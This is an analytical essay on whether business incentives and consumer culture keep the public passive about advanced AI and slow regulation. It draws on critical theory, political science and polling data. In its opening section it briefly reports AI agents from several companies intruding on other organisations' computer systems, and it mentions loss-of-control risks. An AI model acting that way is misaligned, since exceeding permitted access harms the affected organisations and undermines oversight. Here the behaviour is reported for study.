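# Whether business incentives and consumer culture keep the public passive about advanced AI and slow the response to it

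## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed human experts across many tasks, including the systems that leading companies are now building. Some critics attribute the slow political response to advanced AI to business incentives and consumer culture. They argue that companies profit when people adopt AI quickly and worry little about it. Consumer culture, a way of life in which people pursue satisfaction and identity mainly through products and entertainment, then keeps the public comfortable enough to leave the matter alone. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) summarizes an earlier version of this idea from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who argued in 1964 that advanced industrial society absorbs potential opposition and flattens critical thought.

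A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI systems, and more than a billion people use AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes an American "tech-industrial complex" in which a handful of corporations control leading AI research, backed by banks, venture capital and government agencies. China's government is also putting vast resources into AI research.

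People fear several harms from advanced AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that discussion of the largest risks has centred on misuse, such as cyberattacks and new biological weapons, and on loss of control, where an AI system takes abrupt, harmful actions that its makers never intended. It adds a slower route to harm, in which AI replaces human labour and people lose the income that gives them influence as consumers and no longer pay the taxes that give governments a reason to listen to them. Smaller failures of control have already happened. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

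### The four links

The claim is a chain, and each link needs its own evidence.

1. Incentive: companies gain from fast adoption and low public alarm.
2. Pacification: their products, and entertainment generally, lower people's concern or keep it from becoming action.
3. Pressure: weak public pressure lets governments wait.
4. Delay: the response to advanced AI therefore comes later than the risk warrants.

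Business incentives could slow the response to AI without a conspiracy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies have reason to resist some regulation simply to protect future profits, and they cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence state policy and cultural attitudes. They also expect a feedback loop in which economic power buys influence over policy and opinion, and that influence brings more economic power.

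It is unclear whether companies want the public to feel little alarm about AI. Some of their leaders talk publicly about catastrophe, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to moderate its pace. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) is suspicious of corporate alarm, on the grounds that public debate about whether a future system might escape human control draws attention away from who owns the data, who holds the power and who gets the money. A company could therefore benefit from alarm about a hypothetical system even if alarm about its current product would hurt it. Any test of the link between business incentives and public passivity has to identify which kind of alarm a company is trying to calm.

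The sharpest objection is to the pacification link. Jedlička complains that scenarios of gradual decline turn people into static onlookers. In his view, the scenarios include plenty of feedback that worsens the decline and none that slows it, although people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. He also brings in reactance, the psychologists' term for the urge to resist threats to one's freedom. If reactance is strong, putting more AI into people's lives could increase opposition, the reverse of what the chain predicts.

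Even strong public pressure may fail to move a government for reasons unrelated to business. *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, a contribution to a debate among political scientists, lists three conditions for responsive policy. Representatives must perceive correctly what the public wants. Their incentives to deliver it must outweigh their competing incentives, including their own preferences. And they must be able to deliver it despite tight budgets, poor information and legal or political barriers. Company money most directly affects the incentives. Even without that money, policy can be delayed just as much because a legislator misreads the voters or a bill dies in a deadlocked chamber.

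The delay link is also hard to test because people disagree about what response the danger "warrants". Someone who thinks the danger is small will not call the response late, however long it takes. Researchers can only partly get around this by comparing the response with something other than their own estimate of the risk, such as what the public asked for, what governments' own advisers recommended, or how long it took to regulate earlier dangerous technologies.

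### Concern, salience, engagement and responsiveness

People arguing about public passivity often confuse concern, salience, engagement and responsiveness. Suppose a fast road runs past a primary school. Concern is how worried the parents say they are when asked about the road. Salience is how much it matters to them compared with other issues, such as rents and bus fares, for instance when they choose a councillor. Engagement is what they do about it, such as signing a petition, going to a council meeting or walking their children to school another way. Responsiveness is how far the council moves in the direction they want. If they want traffic lights and the council paints a crossing, it has partly responded.

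The parents may all be worried without any of them voting on the issue. The same can happen with AI, so a poll that finds widespread worry is by itself weak evidence about votes or laws. The political science site Good Authority adds that people who care deeply about an issue are more likely to contact officials or join protests, so salience can affect policy even where it changes few votes.

Salience is also the hardest of the four to measure. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that the answers mix up two things, how much a person cares about an issue and how badly things are going on it. In his notation, b is the weight a voter gives an issue, with all of one voter's weights adding up to 1, and |S − Q| is the distance between what the voter wants (S) and what the government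 does or what conditions are (Q). Then

importance as a problem = b × |S − Q|

and the "most important problem" is whichever issue has the largest product. Take an invented voter who gives prices a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.2, and who is content about everything else. On a ten-point scale the distance is 6 for prices and 8 for AI. Prices score 3.0 and AI 1.6, so the voter answers "prices". If inflation then eases and the distance on prices shrinks to 2, prices score 1.0 and the answer becomes "AI", although the voter's view of AI has not moved at all. Wlezien found this kind of movement in American polls from 1973 to 2000: more people named the economy when economic indicators worsened. A low rank for AI can therefore mean that people are indifferent to it, or that groceries have become expensive.

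### Two versions with different predictions

One version of the claim, "dulled concern", is that comfort and distraction keep people from worrying at all. Another, "unheard concern", is that people do worry, but business power keeps their worry from changing policy.

If comfort dulls concern about AI, people should worry little about it, and those who use it most should worry least because they get most of the comfort. If people are concerned but go unheard, worry should be high but have little effect on the law. There could also be a mixed case, in which people worry but are too busy or too well entertained to act. Records of engagement are needed to distinguish this case from one in which people act and lose, because polls would show worry in both.

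Early evidence gives some reason to doubt that using AI products dulls people's concern about AI. Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds strong demand for it even among the heaviest users. But wanting regulation is not quite the same as worrying, and heavy users could still worry less than everyone else. Such a gap wouldn't prove that the products had calmed them, because people who were relaxed about AI to begin with are presumably quicker to start using it. Telling these two explanations apart requires an experiment, or a survey that follows the same people from before they started using AI.

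*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) suggests a way to test whether public concern is going unheard. In December 2025, the researchers showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. These features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. People favored safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on either of the other features. Safety was preferred in every country, though the difference in China was not statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that, of the major powers' approaches, the American one fits these preferences least, including those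 of American respondents.

That mismatch is what we would expect from unheard concern, but measuring it at one moment does not show what caused it. Respondents had to choose between the proposals, so the experiment does not show whether they would ever vote on the subject. It did find that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs leaned less strongly towards safety. Legislators may share that group's outlook, which could explain the mismatch without lobbying. People who trusted technology companies were not significantly less keen on regulation than people who distrusted them, which is mild evidence against dulled concern.

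Together, the two versions risk explaining any public reaction, since they can say that consumer culture has dulled a calm public and that business has silenced an alarmed one. The combined claim is worth testing only if it rules something out. It rules out a rise in public worry that is soon followed by strong law over the industry's objections. It also implies that, other things equal, governments act sooner where AI companies are weak, so equal delay everywhere would count against it.

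### Other reasons policy might be slow

Governments may be waiting because the experts disagree. Jedlička notes that the views of the prominent AI researchers Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. If disagreement is what holds legislators back, measures with wide expert support should pass while disputed ones stall, and laws should come soon after experts agree on a particular danger. Long delays on points where experts already agree would support the claim. This test can't fully separate the two explanations, because financial interests may also distort the experts' debate, as Jedlička thinks they do.

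Rivalry with China gives the US government its own motive to speed up AI development. In remarks quoted by Hendrix, President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". If rivalry explains US policy, Washington would accept rules that don't affect the race, such as protections for children, and resist those that slow the most capable systems. Its position would also shift if the US lead grew or China agreed to limits. Companies can use the same argument to serve their own interests, so it matters whether officials held the view before lobbyists pressed it on them.

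People may also have weighed the risks and decided they want the benefits. AI is useful, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves attribute much of its spread to the value that firms, states and individuals see in it. Someone who understands the risk and accepts it for better medicine or easier work is not passive in the sense the claim requires. If this explanation is right, support for safeguards should fall sharply when a survey question states what people would have to give up for them, and people who know more about the risks should support regulation no more than people who know less. In the seven-country experiment, people who knew more about AI supported regulation more, which is evidence against the second prediction. However, the researchers did not ask participants to give up a product they use.

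Most legislation is slow, and popular bills fail on subjects other than AI too. Good Authority cites gun control and legal immigration reform in the United States, where polls show majority support but small groups of voters who care intensely about the issue keep defeating the bills. If ordinary delay fully explains the slow response to AI, AI bills should take about as long as bills of similar importance on subjects where no wealthy industry objects. Evidence for the claim would be a much longer wait, or a bill that loses its strictest clauses after companies lobby against them.

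Finally, the technology may move too fast for any legislature. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outpace regulators, and to be too complex and opaque for their usual methods of oversight. If speed causes the lag, it should appear in every country, including those with an anxious public and hardly any AI industry. Jedlička contrasts the European Union's stricter AI law and China's binding rules with the voluntary approach of the United States. All three governments face the same technology, so its speed cannot explain why they differ, though it could explain a lag they share. The contrast is also evidence against a simple version of the China explanation, since China has imposed binding rules while racing. However, some of those rules govern what chatbots may say about politics, and a government can tighten control of speech without slowing the technology.

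### What each kind of evidence can test

| Evidence | Link it can test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Company spending and public statements | Incentive | Companies consistently back binding rules that cost them money |
| Experiments on entertainment, consumption and warnings | Pacification | Exposure leaves concern and willingness to act unchanged, or raises them |
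| Opinion surveys | Pacification, through concern and salience | Worry is high and ranks high, among heavy users too |
| Records of AI use, protest and voting | Pacification, through engagement | Worried people act, and refuse products |
| AI laws compared with public opinion | Pressure | Law follows opinion even where companies object |
| Waiting times for rules on earlier technologies | Delay | Rules came just as late where no strong industry stood in the way |

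## Theories that consumer society makes the public passive

Several twentieth-century writers tried to explain why people in rich countries put up with arrangements and sometimes dangers that one might expect them to resist. Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Neil Postman blamed entertainment, Herbert Marcuse blamed comfort, Günther Anders blamed the limits of imagination and Langdon Winner blamed habit. Others have put John Kenneth Galbraith's theory of manufactured wants to political use. Each theory predicts a different kind of public, so evidence against one may not count against another.

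### Entertainment

The German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno fled the Nazis and settled in Los Angeles, close to the film studios. Their essay *The Culture Industry* (1944) described films, radio and magazines as a single system that produces standardized goods. It appeared in 1947 as a chapter of their book *Dialectic of Enlightenment*.

Adorno and Horkheimer argue that because factory and office jobs are repetitive and tiring, people come home wanting amusement that takes no effort. Companies supply it by repeating formulas that have already sold, so an experienced filmgoer can guess the ending from the opening scene. The amusement has the same rhythm as the job, and it restores people for the next day without giving them anything to think about. While they enjoy it, they forget suffering even when it is on the screen. Adorno and Horkheimer call this pleasure flight "from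 the last remaining thought of resistance".

Films also teach resignation more directly. A typist watching a starlet knows that the studios will discover only one girl among a great many, so she concludes that success is luck and effort is pointless. Audiences who watch Donald Duck being beaten learn to accept punishment themselves.

A study could refute part of Adorno and Horkheimer's theory by showing that people who take in a lot of undemanding entertainment think and protest as much as similar people who take in little, and researchers have run tests of that kind on television audiences. The rest of the theory can't be refuted, because Adorno and Horkheimer treat the public's approval of films as part of the system and write that if the public rebels, it can muster only the feeble resistance the industry has taught it. They also write that Orson Welles's departures from the rules of film-making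 confirm those rules.

Adorno and Horkheimer are less confident in the essay than its reputation suggests. They doubt that cinemas divert people as well as the industry boasts, and remark that a housewife may go to one for a few hours' peace in the dark. They end with consumers who feel compelled to buy the industry's products "even though they see through them". Those consumers are hardly deceived. They know what is happening and go along anyway, which would look different from ignorance in a survey.

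Neil Postman, an American media critic, argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that the form of television was enough to make the public passive, even without an industry that manages people's minds. He wrote that the telegraph had already filled newspapers with distant events that readers could do nothing about. Television added pictures, speed and the need to hold an audience. A newsreader spends less than a minute on a disaster, says "now this" and moves on to something unrelated, so viewers never stay with a story long enough to ask what follows from it.

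Postman asked his readers what they planned to do about inflation, crime or nuclear war, and answered that they planned to do nothing. They could vote every few years or give an opinion to a pollster, whose results would become another news item. In his account, people may well be worried, but their worry isn't connected to anything they could do.

Postman also thought that serious programmes did more damage than silly ones, because nobody mistakes a silly programme for public debate. One of his examples was the discussion ABC broadcast in November 1983 after *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war. He complained that the guests, who included Henry Kissinger and Carl Sagan, each gave a short performance and rarely responded to one another's arguments. If he was right, people who watched such a broadcast should have done no more about nuclear weapons than people who missed it. Researchers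 can test this prediction. In June 1982, the year before the broadcast, as many as a million people gathered in New York to call for an end to the nuclear arms race. The march shows that mass action on a technological danger was still possible in a country where television was widespread, though one march cannot refute a claim about the average viewer.

### Manufactured wants

Companies might also keep people busy by giving them new things to want. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith set out the best-known version of this idea in "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). He imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Helping him find the goods would make sense, unless he had bred the demons himself and every purchase stirred them up further, in which case he might do better with fewer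 demons.

Galbraith argued that modern economies create wants in two ways. People want what their neighbours have, so one household's purchase makes other households want the same thing. Companies also create wants by advertising. A later edition of *The Affluent Society* puts total advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion, though Galbraith allowed that not all of it creates wants. He called this dependence of wants on production the "dependence effect". He drew the economic conclusion that if production creates the wants it satisfies, producing more need not leave anyone better off.

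That argument does not imply that people become politically passive. This conclusion requires a separate claim, that pursuing new wants uses up time, money or attention people would otherwise give to public problems. The claim is plausible, but records of how people spend their time could contradict it.

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in 1961, in an essay that DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. He argued that people learn nearly all their wants from others. Nobody would want Jane Austen's novels if no one had written novels, and schools try hard to teach a taste for literature. If being taught made a want worthless, Hayek reasoned, literature would be worthless too. He also distinguished between influencing wants and determining them. Every producer tries to influence consumers, but so do its rivals, and the example of other people has an even stronger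 effect. Consumers then choose among the offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if producers could deliberately decide what people want.

Hayek's reply refutes only part of Galbraith's argument, although DiLorenzo calls it a complete demolition. Hayek is right that a want isn't worthless just because it is learned. His point about competition is weaker where all the sellers want the same thing. Two carmakers compete over which car a family buys, but neither advertises bus travel. AI companies likewise compete over which assistant people use, but they all benefit when people use one. Evidence that demand for a whole class of products held steady after its sellers stopped advertising would weaken Galbraith's causal claim, but it would not settle whether advertising had changed anyone's politics.

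### Comfort that absorbs opposition

Marcuse, who had worked with Horkheimer and Adorno, gave manufactured wants a political role, which Galbraith's chapter does not. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) called a need false if particular interests impose it on a person to repress him and it perpetuates "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". By this definition, most of the usual needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest are false. He held that only vital needs, such as food, clothing and housing, have an unqualified claim to be satisfied.

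In his theory, people are passive because they are satisfied. An efficient economy gives most of them a better life than before. They recognise themselves in their cars, hi-fi sets and split-level homes, and their attachment to these goods ties them to the system that supplies them. Refusing to go along then looks neurotic and futile. People still argue about policy, but only about alternatives that leave the system as it is. Ideas that go beyond it are either rejected or redefined in its terms.

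The second chapter of *One-Dimensional Man* applies the argument to work. Marcuse wrote that machines had made labour less painful and that office jobs were replacing manual ones. Workers were losing the professional independence that had once let them stop production. Owners were becoming bureaucrats, which left workers with no target for their anger. One of his examples is the Caltex oil refinery at Ambès in France, where workers' delegates examined the company's accounts as jealously as conscientious shareholders, and unions agreed to postpone wage claims when the firm needed to invest.

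Marcuse opens the *Introduction to the First Edition* by asking whether the threat of atomic catastrophe protects the forces that keep the threat alive. He argues that the danger from abroad was so obvious that people concentrated on preparing for it and didn't look for its causes at home, while the defence economy made life easier for more and more of them. On this account, fear, like comfort, can keep a public passive if people direct it at a foreign rival. The argument that the United States cannot slow AI development because of China has the same form.

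Anyone who calls other people's needs false has to explain who decides which needs are false. Marcuse answered that individuals, not a tribunal, must decide for themselves, but only once they are free to give their own answer. Until then, a person's statement that he is content does not count against the theory. Marcuse responded similarly to the complaint that he overrated the media, saying that the conditioning starts long before mass broadcasting. An experiment that took away people's televisions would therefore not test his theory.

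Marcuse also concedes in the introduction that the book wavers between two contradictory hypotheses. One is that advanced industrial society can contain fundamental change for the foreseeable future, and the other is that forces exist which may break the containment. Either calm or revolt would fit one of them. But Marcuse did say that containment was the dominant tendency, and events could at least count against that claim.

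Large protests began soon after Marcuse's book came out in 1964. That December, students at Berkeley occupied a university building in a dispute over political speech. Protest against the Vietnam War spread across American campuses, millions of French workers went on strike in May 1968, and about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970. Many of the students came from comfortable homes, and some had read Marcuse. Jacobin's *What Herbert Marcuse Got Right — and Wrong* (2021) notes that Students for a Democratic Society, a leading American student organisation, put the book on its political education curriculum in 1966. The article praises the book's spirit of protest but rejects its despair about change.

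A defender of Marcuse can reply that the system absorbed these movements as well. The French strikes brought higher wages, and President de Gaulle's supporters won the election that followed. But Marcuse was asking why no one overthrew the system, which is a much bigger question than whether governments will control a dangerous technology. If people march against dirty air and get a law against it, Marcuse may call that containment, but the marchers got what they wanted. At the end of 1970 Congress passed a Clean Air Act that ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 percent. A comfortable public had won binding limits on cars, the product in which Marcuse thought people had found their souls, though the deadlines later slipped.

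### Compliance without belief

Marcuse inferred from people's behaviour that they had internalised the system's values. The British sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner disputed this inference in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980). They compared feudal society with early and late capitalism and argued that ruling ideas had mainly united the ruling class. Subordinate groups absorbed these ideas only in part, and modern British workers held an inconsistent mix of views, many of them critical. They argued that people complied chiefly because they had to earn a living.

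If people comply out of economic necessity, their use of a product is weak evidence that they approve of it. An employee whose manager requires an AI tool may use it all day and still want the government to restrict it. The theory can be tested, because it predicts that people with savings or secure jobs will resist more openly than people with the same opinions who can't afford to lose their pay. Economic necessity explains why someone turns up for work, but it doesn't explain well why the same person ignores an issue that worries him when he votes, since a secret ballot doesn't put his pay at risk.

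The American political scientist James C. Scott found dissent among people who might have seemed to an outsider to accept their situation. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s, shortly after combine harvesters had taken away much of the paid work its poorer families depended on. The poor were mostly polite to their richer neighbours' faces, but mocked them and stole rice behind their backs. People in the surrounding region damaged some of the machines, and teams of women tried to avoid planting for farmers who had hired a combine. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott used the term "hidden transcript" for what people say when the powerful are not listening.

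Scott's villagers were reacting to a new technology, and they are strong evidence that silence need not mean consent. But they were poor and dependent on their neighbours, so they show little about how comfort affects people. Their resistance also failed to keep the harvesters out. Scott's idea can be taken too far. If any calm may conceal dissent, no calm public could ever count as evidence against it. Scott avoided this problem by documenting the thefts, the damage and the private talk. In a country where people can answer an anonymous survey without fear, the results should show most of what they would say in private.

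### Imagination and habit

In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), Günther Anders argued that people did not fear the hydrogen bomb enough because their power to act had outgrown their capacity to imagine and feel. Comfort plays little part in his explanation. In his account, a person can mourn one murder victim but has fewer scruples about shooting a hundred people than about killing one, and none about bombing a city, because a city full of the dead remains "a mere word" to him. Fear is limited in the same way, so daily life goes on as usual even though the bomb ought to keep everyone in constant alarm. People occasionally try to feel a fear that matches the danger, fail, and return to ordinary life ashamed, irritated or perhaps relieved.

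Anders called modern people "inverted Utopians", as e-flux's *Nothing but the End to Come?* recounts, because they cannot imagine what they produce, whereas ordinary utopians cannot produce what they imagine. He called the gap between the ability to produce and the ability to imagine the "Promethean gap". The essay on the bomb comes from a German book, now translated as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, which covers radio and television in a separate essay.

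Large organisations widen the gap because many people contribute to building and using such a weapon. Each does his own task conscientiously but sees only that task, so nobody takes responsibility for the whole. Anders thought that people had also handed their responsibility to calculating machines, which work out the best means to a goal but do not assess whether the goal is right.

He left open whether people could stretch their feelings to match their power, and wrote that only repeated attempts could settle the question. His theory can be tested, and it fails if vivid accounts of a catastrophe reliably raise people's fear in proportion to the size of the danger. A simpler explanation is that people feel little fear because they think the catastrophe is unlikely. An experiment could test between these explanations by keeping the stated probability the same and varying only the number of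 victims.

The campaign against nuclear tests in the late 1950s and early 1960s fits Anders's theory fairly well. Campaigners drew attention to radioactive strontium from fallout, which was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. Parents could picture harm on that scale. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, but they kept their bombs. The gap he describes may affect which part of a danger people act against more than whether they act at all.

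Winner (1986), in *The Whale and the Reactor*, offered a more everyday explanation, which he called "technological somnambulism". He argued that people "willingly sleepwalk" (quoted in boundary 2 online's review) while technology remakes the world around them. *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, a teacher's outline of the relevant essay, lists faith in progress as the first cause, meaning the belief that new technology is the only reliable way to improve human life. Winner also blamed the belief that tools are neutral, which implies that all that matters is how each person uses them and that anyone can put a tool down again.

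Winner argued that technologies change the conditions in which people live, including the conditions for refusing them. When a town has spread its shops and jobs along main roads, a resident who hates driving still needs a car. People become dependent one purchase at a time, and by the time they see the result, they have built their routines around it. They become passive mainly through habit, but also because nobody ever asks them for a decision. Still, according to the outline, Winner rejected technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own force and society can only adapt, because it ignores the choices people really have.

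If habit is the cause, opposition should form around technologies that arrive through a visible decision and stay weak around those that households buy for themselves. Nuclear power stations needed sites and licences and drew protests in many countries, whereas people could buy home computers in a shop. But nuclear accidents are also more frightening than home computers, so a fair test has to compare technologies that people consider equally risky. AI offers a closer comparison, between data centres that need planning permission and chatbots that don't. If people resisted both to the same degree, Winner would be wrong. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971 after a public campaign against it, which already disproves a stronger version of his theory, that the public never examines a technology before adopting it.

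### What evidence could decide between them

A survey that found widespread worry about AI would count against some of these theories much more than others. Anders's and Winner's theories both require a public that feels too little or hasn't thought about the matter. Marcuse's could accommodate some worry about a foreign rival, but worry about companies at home would be harder to explain. A worried public would easily fit the theories of Postman and of Abercrombie, Hill and Turner, because in their accounts people lack a way to act or cannot afford to. Testing those accounts requires evidence of what worried people go on to do, and whether they do more when acting becomes easier or less costly.

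The theory of Adorno, Horkheimer and Marcuse is hard to test because a calm public, an angry one and a successful campaign can all count as confirmation. Researchers can still use the idea of absorbed opposition if they define it in advance. They might count opposition as absorbed when companies respond with a new product setting or a voluntary pledge and the campaign then fades without winning a binding rule. A campaign that continued until it won a binding rule would count against the idea. Without a definition like this, researchers cannot use the theory to distinguish a pacified public from one that has considered the risk and judged it small.

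None of these writers specifies how long passivity lasts. The first Earth Day came six years after *One-Dimensional Man*, but a similar delay could be far too long for a technology that changes every few months. Even if a theory of passivity is correct, predicting that the response to AI will come too late also requires a separate estimate of how fast the danger is growing.

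## Theories and statistics on business power over policy

The public can worry about a danger for years without getting a law against it. Political scientists have several theories of how companies hold up policies that most people want. These mainly explain why governments don't act on public concern, and few of them require anyone to be deceived or distracted.

### Why the losers don't organise

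In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups with a shared interest usually fail to organise, even when every member would gain if they did. Suppose that delaying a safety rule is worth $500 million to one firm and costs 100 million people $10 each, for a total of $1 billion, twice the firm's gain. A lobbying campaign costs $20 million and has a one-in-four chance of securing the delay. The firm pays for the campaign because its expected return is 0.25 × $500 million = $125 million.

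A member of the public would lose $10 from the delay. If she spends an evening writing to her representative, and her letter has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the delay, it saves her a thousandth of a cent on average. The 100 million people who would lose money could match the firm's budget by giving 20 cents each, but any one of them could give nothing and get the same protection if the others paid. Olson thought large groups overcame this "free rider" problem only if they could compel people to contribute or offer something that only members receive, such as insurance.

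Raising the stakes barely changes this calculation. If each person stood to lose $10,000, the letter would be worth only one cent. People could therefore be very worried about a technology and still do nothing, even if they watched little television.

Olson's logic explains why the firm starts with an advantage, but it doesn't explain why the firm sometimes loses. It predicts less political activity than there is. Millions of people join environmental groups and vote in national elections, though one vote almost never decides the result, presumably because they feel a duty, are angry or have friends who are going. A politician or campaigner can also organise on the public's behalf. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, pointed to Ralph Nader, whose campaign for car safety in the 1960s helped to win a federal law that benefited millions of drivers who had never organised.

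### Power without lobbying

Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business would hold a "privileged position" even if it had no lobbyists. In a market economy, companies decide where to build, whom to hire and which technologies to develop. A government can forbid an investment but can't usually order one, so it has to offer inducements. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear, so officials have a reason to keep companies content before any company asks. On this theory, a firm paying for new data centres has influence over AI policy simply because it might build them elsewhere.

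If Lindblom is right, governments should give way to business more readily when the economy is weak. David Vogel's history of American business lobbying, *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), fits that prediction. Congress passed a wave of environmental and consumer laws over industry's objections from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, when many Americans took prosperity for granted, and business regained influence as the economy weakened. Those laws are also evidence against any version of the theory in which business always wins.

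In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the British political theorist Steven Lukes described three dimensions of power. Suppose a factory's smoke is making a town ill. The first dimension, and the easiest to observe, is the owner's power to win when the council votes on the smoke. The second is the power to keep the council from voting at all, a form of agenda control that Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had drawn attention to in 1962. Lukes added the third, the power to shape what people want, so that the residents regard smoke as a normal part of life and have no complaint.

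Businesses can ignore public concern if they win votes or block them, but they can also reduce the concern itself by shaping what people want. A researcher who claims that someone has shaped people's wants must show what they would otherwise have wanted, a difficulty Marcuse also faced with his idea of false needs. Lukes accepted that burden and suggested comparing similar places where power differs.

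His main example was Crenson's (1971) study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, in *The un-politics of air pollution*. By Lukes's account, East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, whereas U.S. Steel had founded Gary in 1906 and dominated it. Crenson argued that people in Gary hesitated to raise the issue because they expected the company to resist. The company hardly had to do anything, and its executives agreed sympathetically that the smoke was terrible but took no side, which left campaigners with no opponent. Crenson also drew on interviews with leaders in 51 American cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

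Comparing two cities can't isolate the effect of U.S. Steel's reputation. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which Crenson thought discouraged the issue too, and its residents may have knowingly preferred secure jobs to clean air. The wider survey makes his explanation more plausible, though it has the same problem if cities with powerful industries also depend on them more. Still, the comparison shows a gap in the usual method of studying power. Someone who counted only the council's votes would have found no wins for U.S. Steel in Gary during the 1950s, because pollution never came to a vote.

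### Quiet politics and fading attention

Business influence may also depend on how closely voters follow an issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules determine who controls a country's largest companies, but they are technical and few voters follow them. Culpepper called this kind of policymaking "quiet politics". Politicians gain little from mastering a subject that wins no votes, so they defer to those who know it best, usually managers. He considered this deference and the managers' skill at lobbying more important than campaign donations.

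The chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* predicts that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Once voters pay attention to an issue, a politician can win votes by defying the companies involved, and journalists have an audience for stories about those companies. Executive pay, which angers many voters, is an example of this "noisy politics", in contrast to issues that get little public attention.

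Brexit is a harder test because business cared a great deal about it. Most large British companies wanted to stay in the European Union, but voters chose to leave in 2016. Feldmann and Morgan (2021), in *Brexit and British Business Elites*, treat it as a case of business power under noisy politics. The result agrees with Culpepper's prediction, although a referendum is unusual because it takes the decision away from the legislators whom companies normally lobby.

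A company therefore has a reason to keep its issue quiet. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a 2021 special issue of the journal *Politics & Society*, argues that a policy area's salience is not fixed and that people construct it. For example, a firm can describe a rule as a technical matter for specialists, while its opponents describe the same rule as a question of children's safety. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021), a comment on the special issue, concludes that quiet politics continues to thrive despite a decade of louder, more populist argument about business.

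*Up and Down with Ecology*, by the economist Anthony Downs (1972), suggests another reason for companies to be patient, because public concern about a problem tends to fade. It describes an "issue-attention cycle" that begins when experts know about a problem that most people ignore. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly. People then learn how much a solution would cost and what they themselves would have to give up. Some are discouraged, others get bored, and a newer issue takes over. The old issue gets only occasional attention after that, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive.

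Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if it harms a minority, if its cause also benefits many other people, and if it doesn't stay exciting. AI meets the second condition, since so many people use it, but it would not meet the first if it threatened most people's jobs or safety. Critics of Downs add that public attention can last and that one issue can keep attention on another.

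Together, Culpepper's and Downs's theories predict that the public has a limited period in which to beat an industry. The US government's record offers some support for this, since it has tended to reorganise its agencies in a policy area during or just after the peak of public concern. A company that is losing during that period can ask for distant deadlines, or for an agency to settle the details later, and then lobby when fewer people are watching. The delays to the Clean Air Act's deadlines for carmakers fit that pattern.

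### The test by Gilens and Page

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure business power across many issues. Gilens and Page used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens and his assistants checked whether the government had made the change within four years. They estimated support at the 50th income percentile, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent economic elites.

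They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries. Their index of where the groups stood was

alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

where F is the number of groups in favour, O is the number opposed, and a group that leans only somewhat to one side counts as half. The logarithm makes each additional group matter less. Five opponents and no supporters give −1.79, and ten opponents give −2.40, which is well short of double.

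The coefficients below show how strongly each set of preferences predicted whether a policy changed. All the measures run from 0 to 1.

| Whose preferences | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens appear to influence policy when their preferences are considered alone, but their coefficient falls almost to zero when the calculation includes elites and interest groups. With elites and groups held neutral, the predicted chance of a policy change was about 30 percent whether few or many average citizens favoured it. The chance rose from 18 to 45 percent as support among elites rose from one in five to four in five. It was 16 percent when five groups strongly opposed a change and none supported it, and 47 percent when groups were strongly in favour.

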